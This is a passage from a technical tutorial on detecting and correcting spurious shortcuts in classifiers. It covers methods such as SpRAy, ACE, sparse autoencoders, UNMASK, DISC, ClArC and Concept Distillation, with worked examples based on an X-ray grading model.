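With the 3D shapes, the second classifier always classified the attribution maps correctly, even for images that did not contain the square and belonged to classes the square had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used. Extracted concepts did worst overall and were useful mainly on images that contained the signal. However, the researchers extracted them with a method that predicts which concepts each image contains, so these results do not measure TCAV.

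They also say the original measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known signal measure, while ideal maps scored 1.000.

Both papers can be right, since one mostly tested what people can do with explanations and the other tested what information the explanations contain. The score is not yet practical for auditors because the second classifier needed 140 models with known faults, all involving the same kind of signal, and building such a collection requires already having a signal in mind. The shapes were also far simpler than X-rays. For now, auditors need a way to generate candidate concepts that a person can inspect and test.

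### Clustering attribution maps

Looking through thousands of attribution maps by hand takes too long, and a rare fault is easy to miss. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) SpRAy groups similar maps so that a person can inspect one group at a time. The procedure for one class is as follows.

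1. Compute an attribution map for every image. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Shrinking the maps makes the later steps faster and more robust.
2. Compute the similarity between each map and its nearest neighbours, and set all other similarities to zero. A common choice for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance.
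3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$. The matrix $D$ has each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ close to zero, before a large gap, suggests the number of groups.
4. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the maps, and run an ordinary clustering method on them.
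5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

Suppose two maps highlight the hospital tag and two highlight the lungs. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, so each map's similarities to the other three add up to 1.1. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues correctly suggests two groups.

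Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters of maps for the class "horse". The maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The maps in the other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide ones in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Removing the tag weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

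Their second discovery is better evidence that SpRAy can find something unexpected. They had already examined maps by hand for all 20 classes of a neural network and had missed that it partly recognised aeroplanes by the borders of the image. Large gaps between the eigenvalues led them to a cluster of maps that showed this. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

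A person still has to name what a cluster's images share and decide whether it is a legitimate cue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes this easier by plotting the coordinates from step 4 in two dimensions, where groups may be visible. The auditor can then use the images from a suspicious cluster to start a concept set for TCAV.

SpRAy compares maps position by position, which is probably why the source tag ended up in two clusters. If technicians put the hospital tag in any of the four corners, its maps might split into four groups, each harder to notice than one large group. Blurs and colour casts are also difficult for SpRAy because they cover the whole image. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends clustering attributions from a deeper layer, where the network may represent such overlapping concepts separately,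 but people can't view those attributions as a meaningful picture. The study also used the clusters to label images for correction methods, and found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very unequal groups. A classifier may therefore have a rare fault even if SpRAy finds no cluster for it.

### Cutting images into candidate concepts

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduces ACE, a method that generates its own concept sets. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as examples of one concept. It then computes a TCAV score for each group. For the X-ray grader, one group might contain pieces of rib, another pieces of lung, and a third the hospital tags. The auditor looks at the segments in each high-scoring group, names the group if it has an obvious name, and decides whether the concept should matter for the class.

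This only works if the first step separates the undesired concept from its surroundings. Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation methods on images with their planted signals. The methods isolated the tag as a distinct segment in 25% of the images tested and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A blurred background has no outline to cut along, and a segment of it would look like any other piece of background.

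The 25% may be less damaging than it sounds, since 1,000 tagged films would still give 250 clean pictures of the tag, more than enough for a concept set. But 40 tagged films would give only about ten, which the grouping step could easily lose among thousands of other segments. The researchers tested only the segmentation, so it is unclear how often ACE would have ranked the tag highly. Any group ACE does find still needs all the usual checks, because the final step is an ordinary TCAV score.

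### Features from inside the network

A sparse autoencoder searches for candidate concepts in a layer's activations instead of in the pixels, so in principle it can find a concept that has no outline. It is a small network whose encoder turns the $d$ activations into a longer list of $m$ feature values. One common version keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The decoder then combines the $k$ remaining features to reconstruct the original activations, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Because only $k$ features are available for any input, many features each come to respond to one recognisable thing.

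Each feature has a decoder vector, which is a direction in the layer's activations. An auditor could use this vector in place of a CAV and compute conceptual sensitivities along it without first collecting examples. The feature has no name, though, so a person has to name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) did this in *BlueGlass* with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in images from a text description. They looked at the 64 detected objects that activated each feature most. Some features stood for animals or parts of objects. Another, which stood for hands, was often active when the model predicted "knife" or "cell phone", sometimes in images where the object was absent or hard to make out. The researchers suggest that the model may be using the hand as a shortcut.

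That is plausible, but the evidence is only that the feature and the predictions occur together. People usually hold knives and phones in their hands, so a feature for hands would often be active near them even if it had no effect on the prediction. A better test would be to set the feature to zero and count how many "knife" predictions disappear.

The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a language model's feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model was given ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also warn that changing a feature can work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. In the X-ray example, an autoencoder trained on films from the two original hospitals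 might learn one feature for "tagged film of a very sick patient", because tags and severe illness often occur together in those films. Adding films that show one without the other would give the autoencoder a better chance of learning separate features.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Reading through thousands of features is slow, so it would help to know which ones are suspicious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) proposes a way to rank the features of vision transformers, which are image networks that divide a picture into patches and process them together.

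They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Besides describing activations with a few features, it learns how the features in one layer contribute to the computations of later layers. These connections are fixed after training, so the researchers can read them from the transcoder's weights without choosing an input. For an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, the strength of the connection is

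$$w_{s \to t} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Bigr\rangle$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is what $s$ adds to layer $l$, the sum covers the layers between the two features, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the pattern that activates $t$. The angle brackets mean the same as the dot in the formula for conceptual sensitivity. The network of all these connections is the model's global concept circuit.

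The search for spurious concepts first finds the feature with the most influence on the class's logit. It then counts how often each earlier feature is active together with that one in images of the class from three datasets. A strongly connected earlier feature counts as spurious if it is rarely active in these images, and as causal if it is often active. For an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search flagged "graffiti" for the class "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird". Both match what earlier researchers had found by other means.

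Two examples are encouraging but give little indication of how many spurious concepts the search misses or how many of its suggestions are wrong. It probably makes some wrong suggestions, because it looks for strong connections between features that rarely occur together, and Chen and colleagues point out that interference between such features can also produce strong connections. They tested the connections by disabling the ten most strongly connected features for each of 50 classes. This lowered the network's average accuracy from 0.70 to 0.60, while disabling random features lowered it to 0.66. When they multiplied each connection's strength by how often the two features were active together, disabling the top ten lowered accuracy to 0.44, but this weighting favours common features, which makes rare ones harder to find.

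Many spurious concepts are common, which is a more basic problem for an auditor. In the earlier X-ray grader example, 90% of severe films have a hospital tag. If the images used for counting come from the same two hospitals, the tag would have a strong connection and be active most of the time, so the search would label it causal. The search could also label a legitimate but uncommon sign of disease spurious. The counting images therefore have to come from somewhere the correlation doesn't hold, which is hard to arrange for a concept nobody has named. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people must still interpret the features and that their circuits do not fully capture cause and effect.

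### Shortcuts in text

In text, a candidate concept can be a short program that checks for a pattern, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) uses such programs to automate the search, then tests whether the classifier depends on the patterns it finds.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't be necessary for the task. It writes each one as a rule that is either true or false for a given text.
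2. A second language model checks the rules against the examples and sends faulty ones back for correction. The pipeline then merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the rules that are associated with a label, after correcting for the number of tests. The association must also hold in a separate part of the data.
4. The next test uses texts in which the rule is true but the usual label is wrong. If the classifier chooses that label more often than it does for texts without the pattern, the rule stays in.
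5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and another checks the result. If the probability of the label falls by more than a set threshold, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier depends on the pattern.

In the main test, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, including two known shortcuts, words shared by the two sentences and negation in the second. The final step confirmed nine patterns for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa.

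One of the rejected patterns had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher with this pattern than without it, but neither model depended on it. Similarly, some of Goyal and colleagues' networks did not depend on the pasted objects.

The search found ten words or patterns in each of two collections of film reviews and similar texts labelled by sentiment. Five in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough texts for the final test, and the classifier depended on none of those. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. Since the edits preserve the meaning, a classifier that recognises sentiment should give much the same answer after "wonderful" becomes "excellent". The result comes from one model and one training run.

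The pipeline also searched a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Without seeing any identity-group labels, it found patterns covering six of the eight groups that people had labelled, missing "male" and "female". The final step confirmed all ten selected patterns for both models. One of the ten was derogatory language, which is a legitimate sign of toxicity, so a person still has to judge whether each pattern is undesired.

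The edits are a manageable weakness. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If several patterns occur in the same text, the pipeline usually removes them together, so the measured effect can overstate what each contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that UNMASK can't find a shortcut that no such rule can express, like a topic or writing style.

The same restriction makes it hard to transfer to images, where few concepts can be defined by a simple rule about pixels. However, medical images come with records of the hospital, the scanner and the date. An auditor could write rules about those records, test whether each is associated with the grades, and then look for what it corresponds to in the image. The auditor might find the hospital tag this way, but not an artefact unrelated to the records.

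### Testing what a search turns up

The correction for multiple tests matters even more after a search. The transcoder that Chen and colleagues trained has 6,144 features. If an auditor tested each one against a class at $p < 0.05$, about 307 would pass on average even if none had any effect. A candidate that passes the corrected test on fresh images still needs a proper concept set, a check of its CAV and a test on edited inputs.

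If the search finds nothing, the auditor needs to know how likely it was to find a fault. With access to the training data, the auditor can estimate this using the approach of Adebayo and colleagues, which is to plant a known signal, retrain the model until its spurious score is high, and give it to someone who hasn't been told what the signal is. Suppose the search uncovers a planted tag in nine out of ten such models and a planted blur in one out of ten. Finding nothing in the real model would then be fair evidence against a hidden tag of that kind, but almost no evidence against a hidden blur.

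## Correcting the model

If an audit shows that the X-ray grader relies on the hospital tag, its developers can change the training data so that the tag no longer predicts the grade, or remove the tag's direction from the activations. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, with a penalty for relying on the tag.

Changing the data removes the cause of the fault, because the cue no longer predicts the label. It doesn't require a CAV, but the necessary films may be hard to get. Removing the direction is the quickest option and sometimes needs no training, but it affects every class and can remove useful information too. A penalty takes more computation, but it can target a single class and lets the model learn better cues in place of the tag.

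### Changing the training data

The films that help most are bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious concept and the true label disagree with their usual pairing. For the tag, these are untagged severe films and tagged films that aren't severe. Suppose the training set has the same make-up as the test set in the earlier example:

| | Severe | Not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 450 | 50 |
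| Untagged | 50 | 450 |

The developers could discard films until 50 remained in each cell, but that would leave only 200 of the 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that discarded images also contain useful features. Collecting 400 more films of each rare kind would be better, if such films exist.

An easier option is to edit the films. The developers could paint the tag out of 200 tagged severe films and paste it into 200 untagged non-severe films, which would put 250 films in each cell. As with a retouched concept set, the model could learn to detect the editing, so the developers would need to make similar edits to films in the other cells. Editing also wouldn't remove the other differences between the two hospitals, such as the scanner.

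#### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

A counterfactual is a slightly changed version of an input that gets a different prediction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses such images to find out what a model relies on and to produce the bias-conflicting examples that its training data lacks. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, with the detection of ovarian follicles in tissue images as one application. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the procedure:

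1. For each training image, an image generator makes a change that switches the classifier's prediction to another class.
2. A teacher, who can be a human expert, compares the two images and judges whether the feature that properly determines the class has changed.
3. If it has, the new image gets the label of the new class. If it hasn't, the new image keeps the original label.
4. The developers add the new images to the training data, train the model on them and repeat the process.

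The generator might erase the tag from a severe film and leave the lungs unchanged, and the grader might then switch to "not severe". A doctor would still call the edited film severe, so it would go into the training data as a severe film without a tag.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a version of this method that keeps only the images in which the proper feature did not change. The other images mostly belong to groups that are already common, so adding them would make the imbalance worse. The study found this method the most consistently effective of those it compared. The method also works, the study explains, when the training data contain no bias-conflicting examples, whereas reweighting existing images can't.

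The method needs no concept set, so it can expose a cue that nobody listed. But it depends heavily on the image generator. Faint noise that means nothing to a person can change a neural network's prediction, so the generator has to produce changes that are small, realistic and visible. The version in the reproducibility study uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the changes realistic, and uses a smoother copy of the classifier to work out what to change.

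The teacher also has to judge every generated image, which takes time. The method is hard to apply to many classes because each counterfactual covers one switch from one class to another. The number of possible switches grows from six with three grades to 999,000 with 1,000 classes.

#### Using concept scores to choose what to balance

If a class has several spurious concepts, the developers need to know which ones to balance. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) proposes a method, DISC, that looks for concepts whose usefulness varies between subsets of the data. For example, a bed may help identify cats in indoor photographs but not outdoor ones, whereas the shape of a cat helps in both.

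DISC starts with a bank of 224 concepts, each defined by 200 images from a text-to-image generator, and trains a CAV for each one in the layer before the output. It then clusters the training images within each class and combines clusters from different classes into subsets called environments. For environment $j$, let $M_{j,y}$ be the gradient of the average training loss with respect to the last layer's weights for class $y$. The score of concept $i$ is

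$$S_i = \operatorname{Var}_j\bigl(v_i \cdot M_{j,y}\bigr)$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's CAV and $y$ is the class most strongly associated with it. If "bed" has the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three environments, its variance is about 0.11. If "cat ears" has 0.5 in all three, its variance is zero. Wu and colleagues call this score "concept sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the conceptual sensitivity behind TCAV.

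The method then blends images of the high-scoring concepts into images of the other classes without changing their labels. If beds score high for cats, it blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs. It recomputes the scores in every round of training, because a model that stops relying on one spurious concept may start relying on another.

One of the tests used Waterbirds, an image dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the landbirds have land in the background, compared with 4% of the waterbirds. The most informative result is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by pairing each class with the presence or absence of the spurious concept.

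| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| More weight on the rare groups | 96.3% | 76.2% |
| DISC | 93.8% | 88.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 90.6% |

DISC raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points and lowered average accuracy by about 3. GroupDRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, did slightly better for the worst group but requires a group label for every training image. Wu and colleagues also used group information for DISC on this dataset, giving the rare groups extra weight to stabilise the results. The extra weight may account for part of the gain, although on its own it reached only 76.2%.

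The concept bank doesn't have to contain the exact concept. When "bamboo" and "forest" were removed, DISC picked "canopy", "ground" and "plant" for landbirds instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On skin images with seven spurious attributes, DISC raised the AUC from 0.364 to 0.551, which was the best result of all the methods tested but barely better than chance.

DISC can't identify a spurious concept that is equally useful in every environment. Wu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cat is on a bed. If every severe film had a hospital tag, DISC would have the same problem.

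### Removing the direction from the activations

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which use a CAV to correct a trained model. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts an extra step after the layer in which the CAV was trained. This step replaces an input's activations $a$ with

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z = a - (v \cdot a - v \cdot z)\,v$$

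where $v$ is the CAV, $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation vector of images without the concept. The formula sets the component along the CAV to the same value for every input and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Suppose the CAV for the tag is (0.6, 0.8) and a film has the activations (2, 1). The film's component along the CAV is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the average for untagged films is 0.5, the film exceeds it by 1.5, so the step subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). This leaves (1.1, −0.2), whose component along the CAV is 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5. The later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish tagged films from untagged ones.

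The developers should train the CAV on films of a single class, for instance severe films with and without the tag. According to the reproducibility study, a CAV trained on mixed classes would also represent whatever distinguishes severe films from the rest. If the developers fine-tune the model afterwards, they have to keep the earlier layers fixed, or the network could learn to represent the tag in a different direction.

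#### The loss of useful information

P-ClArC assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to the CAV, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls a strong assumption. Suppose that fluid in the lung adds (1, 0) to the activations in the example, and that the "severe" logit is half the sum of the two activations. Fluid then raises the logit by 0.5. But (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along the CAV, and P-ClArC removes it, leaving (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Fluid now raises the logit by only 0.08, so the model has lost most of its response to a real sign of disease.

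Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that P-ClArC improved VGG-16's accuracy in one test and reduced it in another. In the first, they brightened hand X-rays of one age group in the training data, so the network learned to use brightness as a cue. P-ClArC raised its accuracy on brightened test images from 49.8% to 77.4% without lowering its accuracy on normal ones. In the second, the network classified people in portraits as blond or not, and the spurious cue was a collar. P-ClArC lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 56.6% on the ordinary test set and from 82.8% to 60.8% on people with collars.

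A related version, A-ClArC, adds the concept instead of removing it. It uses the same formula, but $z$ is the average for images with the concept, so the later layers process every film as if it had the tag. Since the model associates the tag with severe disease, it would at first classify too many films as severe. Fine-tuning then trains the later layers not to rely on the tag.

Both methods treat all classes alike, which is a problem if a concept is spurious for one class and legitimate for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, which led a network to learn to associate timestamps with that class. Both methods reduced the network's accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which displayed numbers are a legitimate cue.

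P-ClArC also makes the original CAV useless for checking the correction. Moving an activation along that CAV before the inserted projection doesn't change the output, so the conceptual sensitivity is exactly zero, even if the model still detects the tag through another direction.

### Penalising reliance during fine-tuning

Adding a second term to the training loss penalizes the model for relying on the concept as well as for wrong answers. This term can apply to marked regions of individual images or to the concept's direction across a class.

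#### Marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient of the output with respect to input features that an expert has marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, the penalty for one image is

$$\sum_i \left(A_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ is a pixel, and $A_i$ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. If someone marks the tag in each film, the penalty is small only when changing the tag's pixels hardly affects the output. For cases without expert annotation, they also describe an unsupervised version that produces several classifiers with different decision boundaries, from which an expert could presumably choose.

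This is a local correction, since each image has its own marked region. It suits a hospital tag, which is easy to outline. The drawback is the labour of marking the images. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes the need for such extra data as a major limitation of methods that match a model's attention to people's. The penalty also can't separate two features that share the same pixels. To correct for a colour cast or a change in brightness, the expert would have to mark the whole image, including the lungs.

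#### Concept directions

A penalty on a CAV needs only labels for which images contain the concept, and it works for cues that have no outline. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, define the concept loss as

$$L_C(x) = \bigl|\cos\bigl(\nabla L_o(f_l(x)),\, v_C^l\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $L_o$ is the ordinary training loss and the gradient is taken with respect to the activations of layer $l$. The loss is 0 when the gradient is at right angles to the CAV and 1 when the two are parallel. During fine-tuning, the model minimises $L_o + \lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the absolute value, the model could reduce the penalty by learning the opposite bias, for instance by treating the tag as evidence against severe disease.

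Replacing $L_C$ with $1 - L_C$ makes the model more sensitive to a concept, which could help if the model ignores fluid in the lung. But because of the absolute value, this new term is equally low whether fluid counts for or against "severe", so only the ordinary training loss favours the correct sign.

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues added to the ClArC family, penalises the square of the conceptual sensitivity:

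$$L_{RR}(x) = \Bigl(\nabla_a\bigl[m \cdot h_l(a)\bigr] \cdot v\Bigr)^2$$

Here $a = f_l(x)$, $h_l(a)$ lists the outputs for all the classes, and $m$ contains a weight for each class. To correct only "severe", the developers set its weight to 1 and the others to 0. In the tench example, this let the researchers correct one class while preserving the network's accuracy on digital clocks. Correcting a single class also comes closest to what the retinopathy doctor wanted, although the penalty pushes a concept's influence towards zero rather than a chosen level.

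To correct all the classes, Dreyer and colleagues recommend setting each weight randomly to −1 or 1 for every image, because with fixed weights the tag's effects on different classes can cancel out. For example, if the tag raises the "severe" output by 1 and lowers the "mild" output by 1, weights of 1 and 1 give a total of 0, so the penalty is 0 even though the tag affects both outputs. With random signs, the penalty is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

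RR-ClArC penalizes the strength of the tag's effect, so its squared penalty shrinks with the gradient. The concept loss penalizes the tag's share of the gradient, measured by a cosine that doesn't depend on the gradient's size. For example, with the CAV (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 0.6, so the squared penalty is 0.36 and the cosine is 0.6. If the gradient shrinks to (0.1, 0), the squared penalty falls to 0.0036 but the cosine stays at 0.6.

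Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. Three involved the hand X-rays, timestamps and collars, and the fourth used skin images in which they had hidden a faint pattern. Each cell in the table gives an EfficientNet-B0 network's accuracy first on clean or ordinary test images, then on images that contain the cue.

| Method | Hand X-rays, brightness | Skin images, hidden pattern | Photographs, timestamp | Portraits, collar |
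|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.2 / 44.3 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Marked regions | 78.4 / 49.6 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 65.2 / 35.1 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.6 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in all four tasks. It lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points in two of them, probably because the CAV also represented something useful. Marking regions did nearly as well for the collar but much worse for brightness, as expected. It also added about 73% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 20% for RR-ClArC.

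These results depend on which CAV is used. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to a VGG-16 network that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. On images with timestamps, its accuracy rose from 28% to 36% with an SVM's CAV and to 69% with a Pattern-CAV. For band-aids, a real artefact in the same collection, accuracy rose from 75% to 78% with the SVM's CAV and to 79% with the Pattern-CAV. These gains were smaller because the network had relied less on band-aids. The Pattern-CAV is therefore a good default, but it still needs the alignment checks.

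*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* raises a more general objection to penalties on explanations. Researchers have shown that a network can be altered to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions, so a model might satisfy the penalty and still use the spurious concept. The improvements in the table make this unlikely for RR-ClArC in these tasks, because the researchers measured accuracy on images with the cue, not just the size of the penalty.

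### Concept Distillation

A CAV from a biased model may also be biased, like the entangled CAVs for "red" and "triangle" in the Elements images. If every red digit in the training data is a zero, penalising the CAV for "red" could also discourage the network from using the shape of a zero.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour. They trained a CAV for "red" on patches of colour, then measured how closely its direction matched a network's activations for different images. In the biased network, the similarity was −0.023 for red patches and −0.019 for red zeros, so the CAV did not pick out red. With a CAV from a better-informed network, mapped into the biased network's activations, the similarity was 0.287 for red patches and −0.044 for red zeros. The researchers interpret the biased network's figures as confusion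 between red and zero. The difference between those two figures is too small to show that, but the CAV was clearly a poor basis for a correction.

Concept Distillation takes the CAV for correcting a model, the student, from a second network, the teacher. The teacher is DINO, an image network trained on a large number of images without labels.

1. Run the concept images and counterexamples through both networks and record their activations.
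2. Train a small network to convert the teacher's activations into the student's.
3. Train the CAV on the converted activations.
4. Fine-tune the student with the ordinary loss and the concept loss for this CAV.

The conversion network is deliberately small. Larger ones matched the student's activations more closely but produced a less accurate student. A perfect conversion would reproduce the student's own confused representation of the concept, so the teacher would add nothing.

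The researchers also changed the gradient in the concept loss so that it could work at an intermediate layer. They group the activations of each class into $K$ clusters with centres $P_1, \ldots, P_K$, called prototypes, and replace $L_o$ in the concept loss with

$$L_p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_l(x) - P_k \rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L_p$ is $2(f_l(x) - \bar{P})$, where $\bar{P}$ is the average of the centres. It points from the centre of the class to the image's own activations, so the penalty is high for images that differ from the rest of their class mainly along the concept direction. Unlike the gradient in RR-ClArC, it doesn't depend on the later layers, so it measures the model's reliance on the concept less directly. It still worked better in tests on ColorMNIST, with an accuracy of 41.83%, compared with 30.94% for the gradient of the ordinary loss and 25.55% for that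 of the logit.

#### Accuracy

Tests of the method used four datasets with strong spurious cues. In ColorMNIST, the test set reverses the training colours. DecoyMNIST has grey patches at the edge of the image that indicate the digit, and TextureMNIST gives each digit its own texture. BFFHQ contains portraits for classifying gender, with young women and old men in the training data and old women and young men in the test set. The local penalty in the last column comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

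| Dataset | Original model | Concept loss, no teacher | With teacher | With teacher and local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1% | 26.97% | 41.83% | 50.93% |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.84% | 87.49% | 98.58% | 98.98% |
| TextureMNIST | 11.23% | 38.72% | 48.82% | 56.57% |
| BFFHQ | 56.87% | 59.4% | 63% | – |

The teacher helped on every dataset. On ColorMNIST, the original model scored far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so it must have relied almost entirely on colour. The best version got about half of the digits right. On digits with random colours, its accuracy was 46.62%, up from 16.63%. This is a large improvement but still poor for handwritten digits, so the model had only partly learned to use shape.

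The local penalty alone reached 99.0% on DecoyMNIST, slightly better than Concept Distillation, because the patches are easy to mark. On ColorMNIST it stayed at 0.1%, since a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The gain on BFFHQ is modest for a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. DFA, an earlier method that uses bias-conflicting examples, reached 61.27%.

The teacher must have learned the concept and must not share the student's bias. When Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on ColorMNIST, the student's accuracy was 40.47% if 5% of the teacher's training data had the usual colours, but 23.23% if 90% did, which is lower than the 26.97% it reached without a teacher. Accuracy was similarly low, at 23.6%, with a teacher that had not learned colour because it was trained only on grey digits. For the X-ray grader, a teacher trained on everyday photographs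 might recognise a metal tag but is less likely to recognise a concept such as "portable scanner".

#### What happened to the TCAV scores

Gupta and colleagues also report TCAV scores for each spurious concept before and after the correction. The last column gives the gain from the original model to the best version in the previous table.

| Dataset | Concept | TCAV score before | TCAV score after | Gain in accuracy (points) |
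|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 0.52 | 0.21 | 50.8 |
| DecoyMNIST | Patches | 0.57 | 0.45 | 46.1 |
| TextureMNIST | Textures | 0.68 | 0.43 | 45.3 |
| BFFHQ | Age | 0.78 | 0.13 | 6.1 |

The original score for colour was close to 0.5, although the model failed on almost every digit when the colours were reversed. One likely reason is that the concept set contrasted patches of colour with random shapes. The CAV therefore represents colour in general, but the model relied on particular colours for particular digits, so positive and negative sensitivities may have cancelled out. A biased CAV could also have contributed. An auditor who tested only this concept might have cleared a model that depended almost completely on colour.

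The falls in score don't match the gains in accuracy either. The score for age fell the most, by 0.65, but accuracy on that task rose the least. The score for patches fell by only 0.12, while accuracy rose by 46 points. We can't expect an exact match because the tasks differ in difficulty, but a larger fall evidently doesn't mean a better correction.

It is unclear which way the TCAV score should move. Gupta and colleagues treat a lower score as an improvement, whereas Dreyer and colleagues aim for 0.5. By Dreyer and colleagues' standard, the scores for colour and age got worse, because they ended further from 0.5, at 0.21 and 0.13. Neither target is reliable, since even a concept with almost no effect can score close to 0 or 1, as colour did for Schrouff and colleagues' bars. In Dreyer and colleagues' timestamp test with EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC reached nearly the same accuracy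 on images with timestamps (69.9% and 70.8%), but their TCAV scores were 0.90 and 0.56.

### Removing concepts from language models

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, removes chosen concepts from a language model's activations while the model is being fine-tuned on a new task. Mu and Chen (2026) write in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* that the method is meant to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias.

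Mu and Chen apply a similar idea to clinical notes, which contain templates, separators and standard phrases that may predict an outcome without describing the patient. Their method, CAST, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations. A second language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature as relevant to the task or as an artefact. During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts the artefacts from the activations $h_t$ of each token, which is a word or part of a word:

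$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

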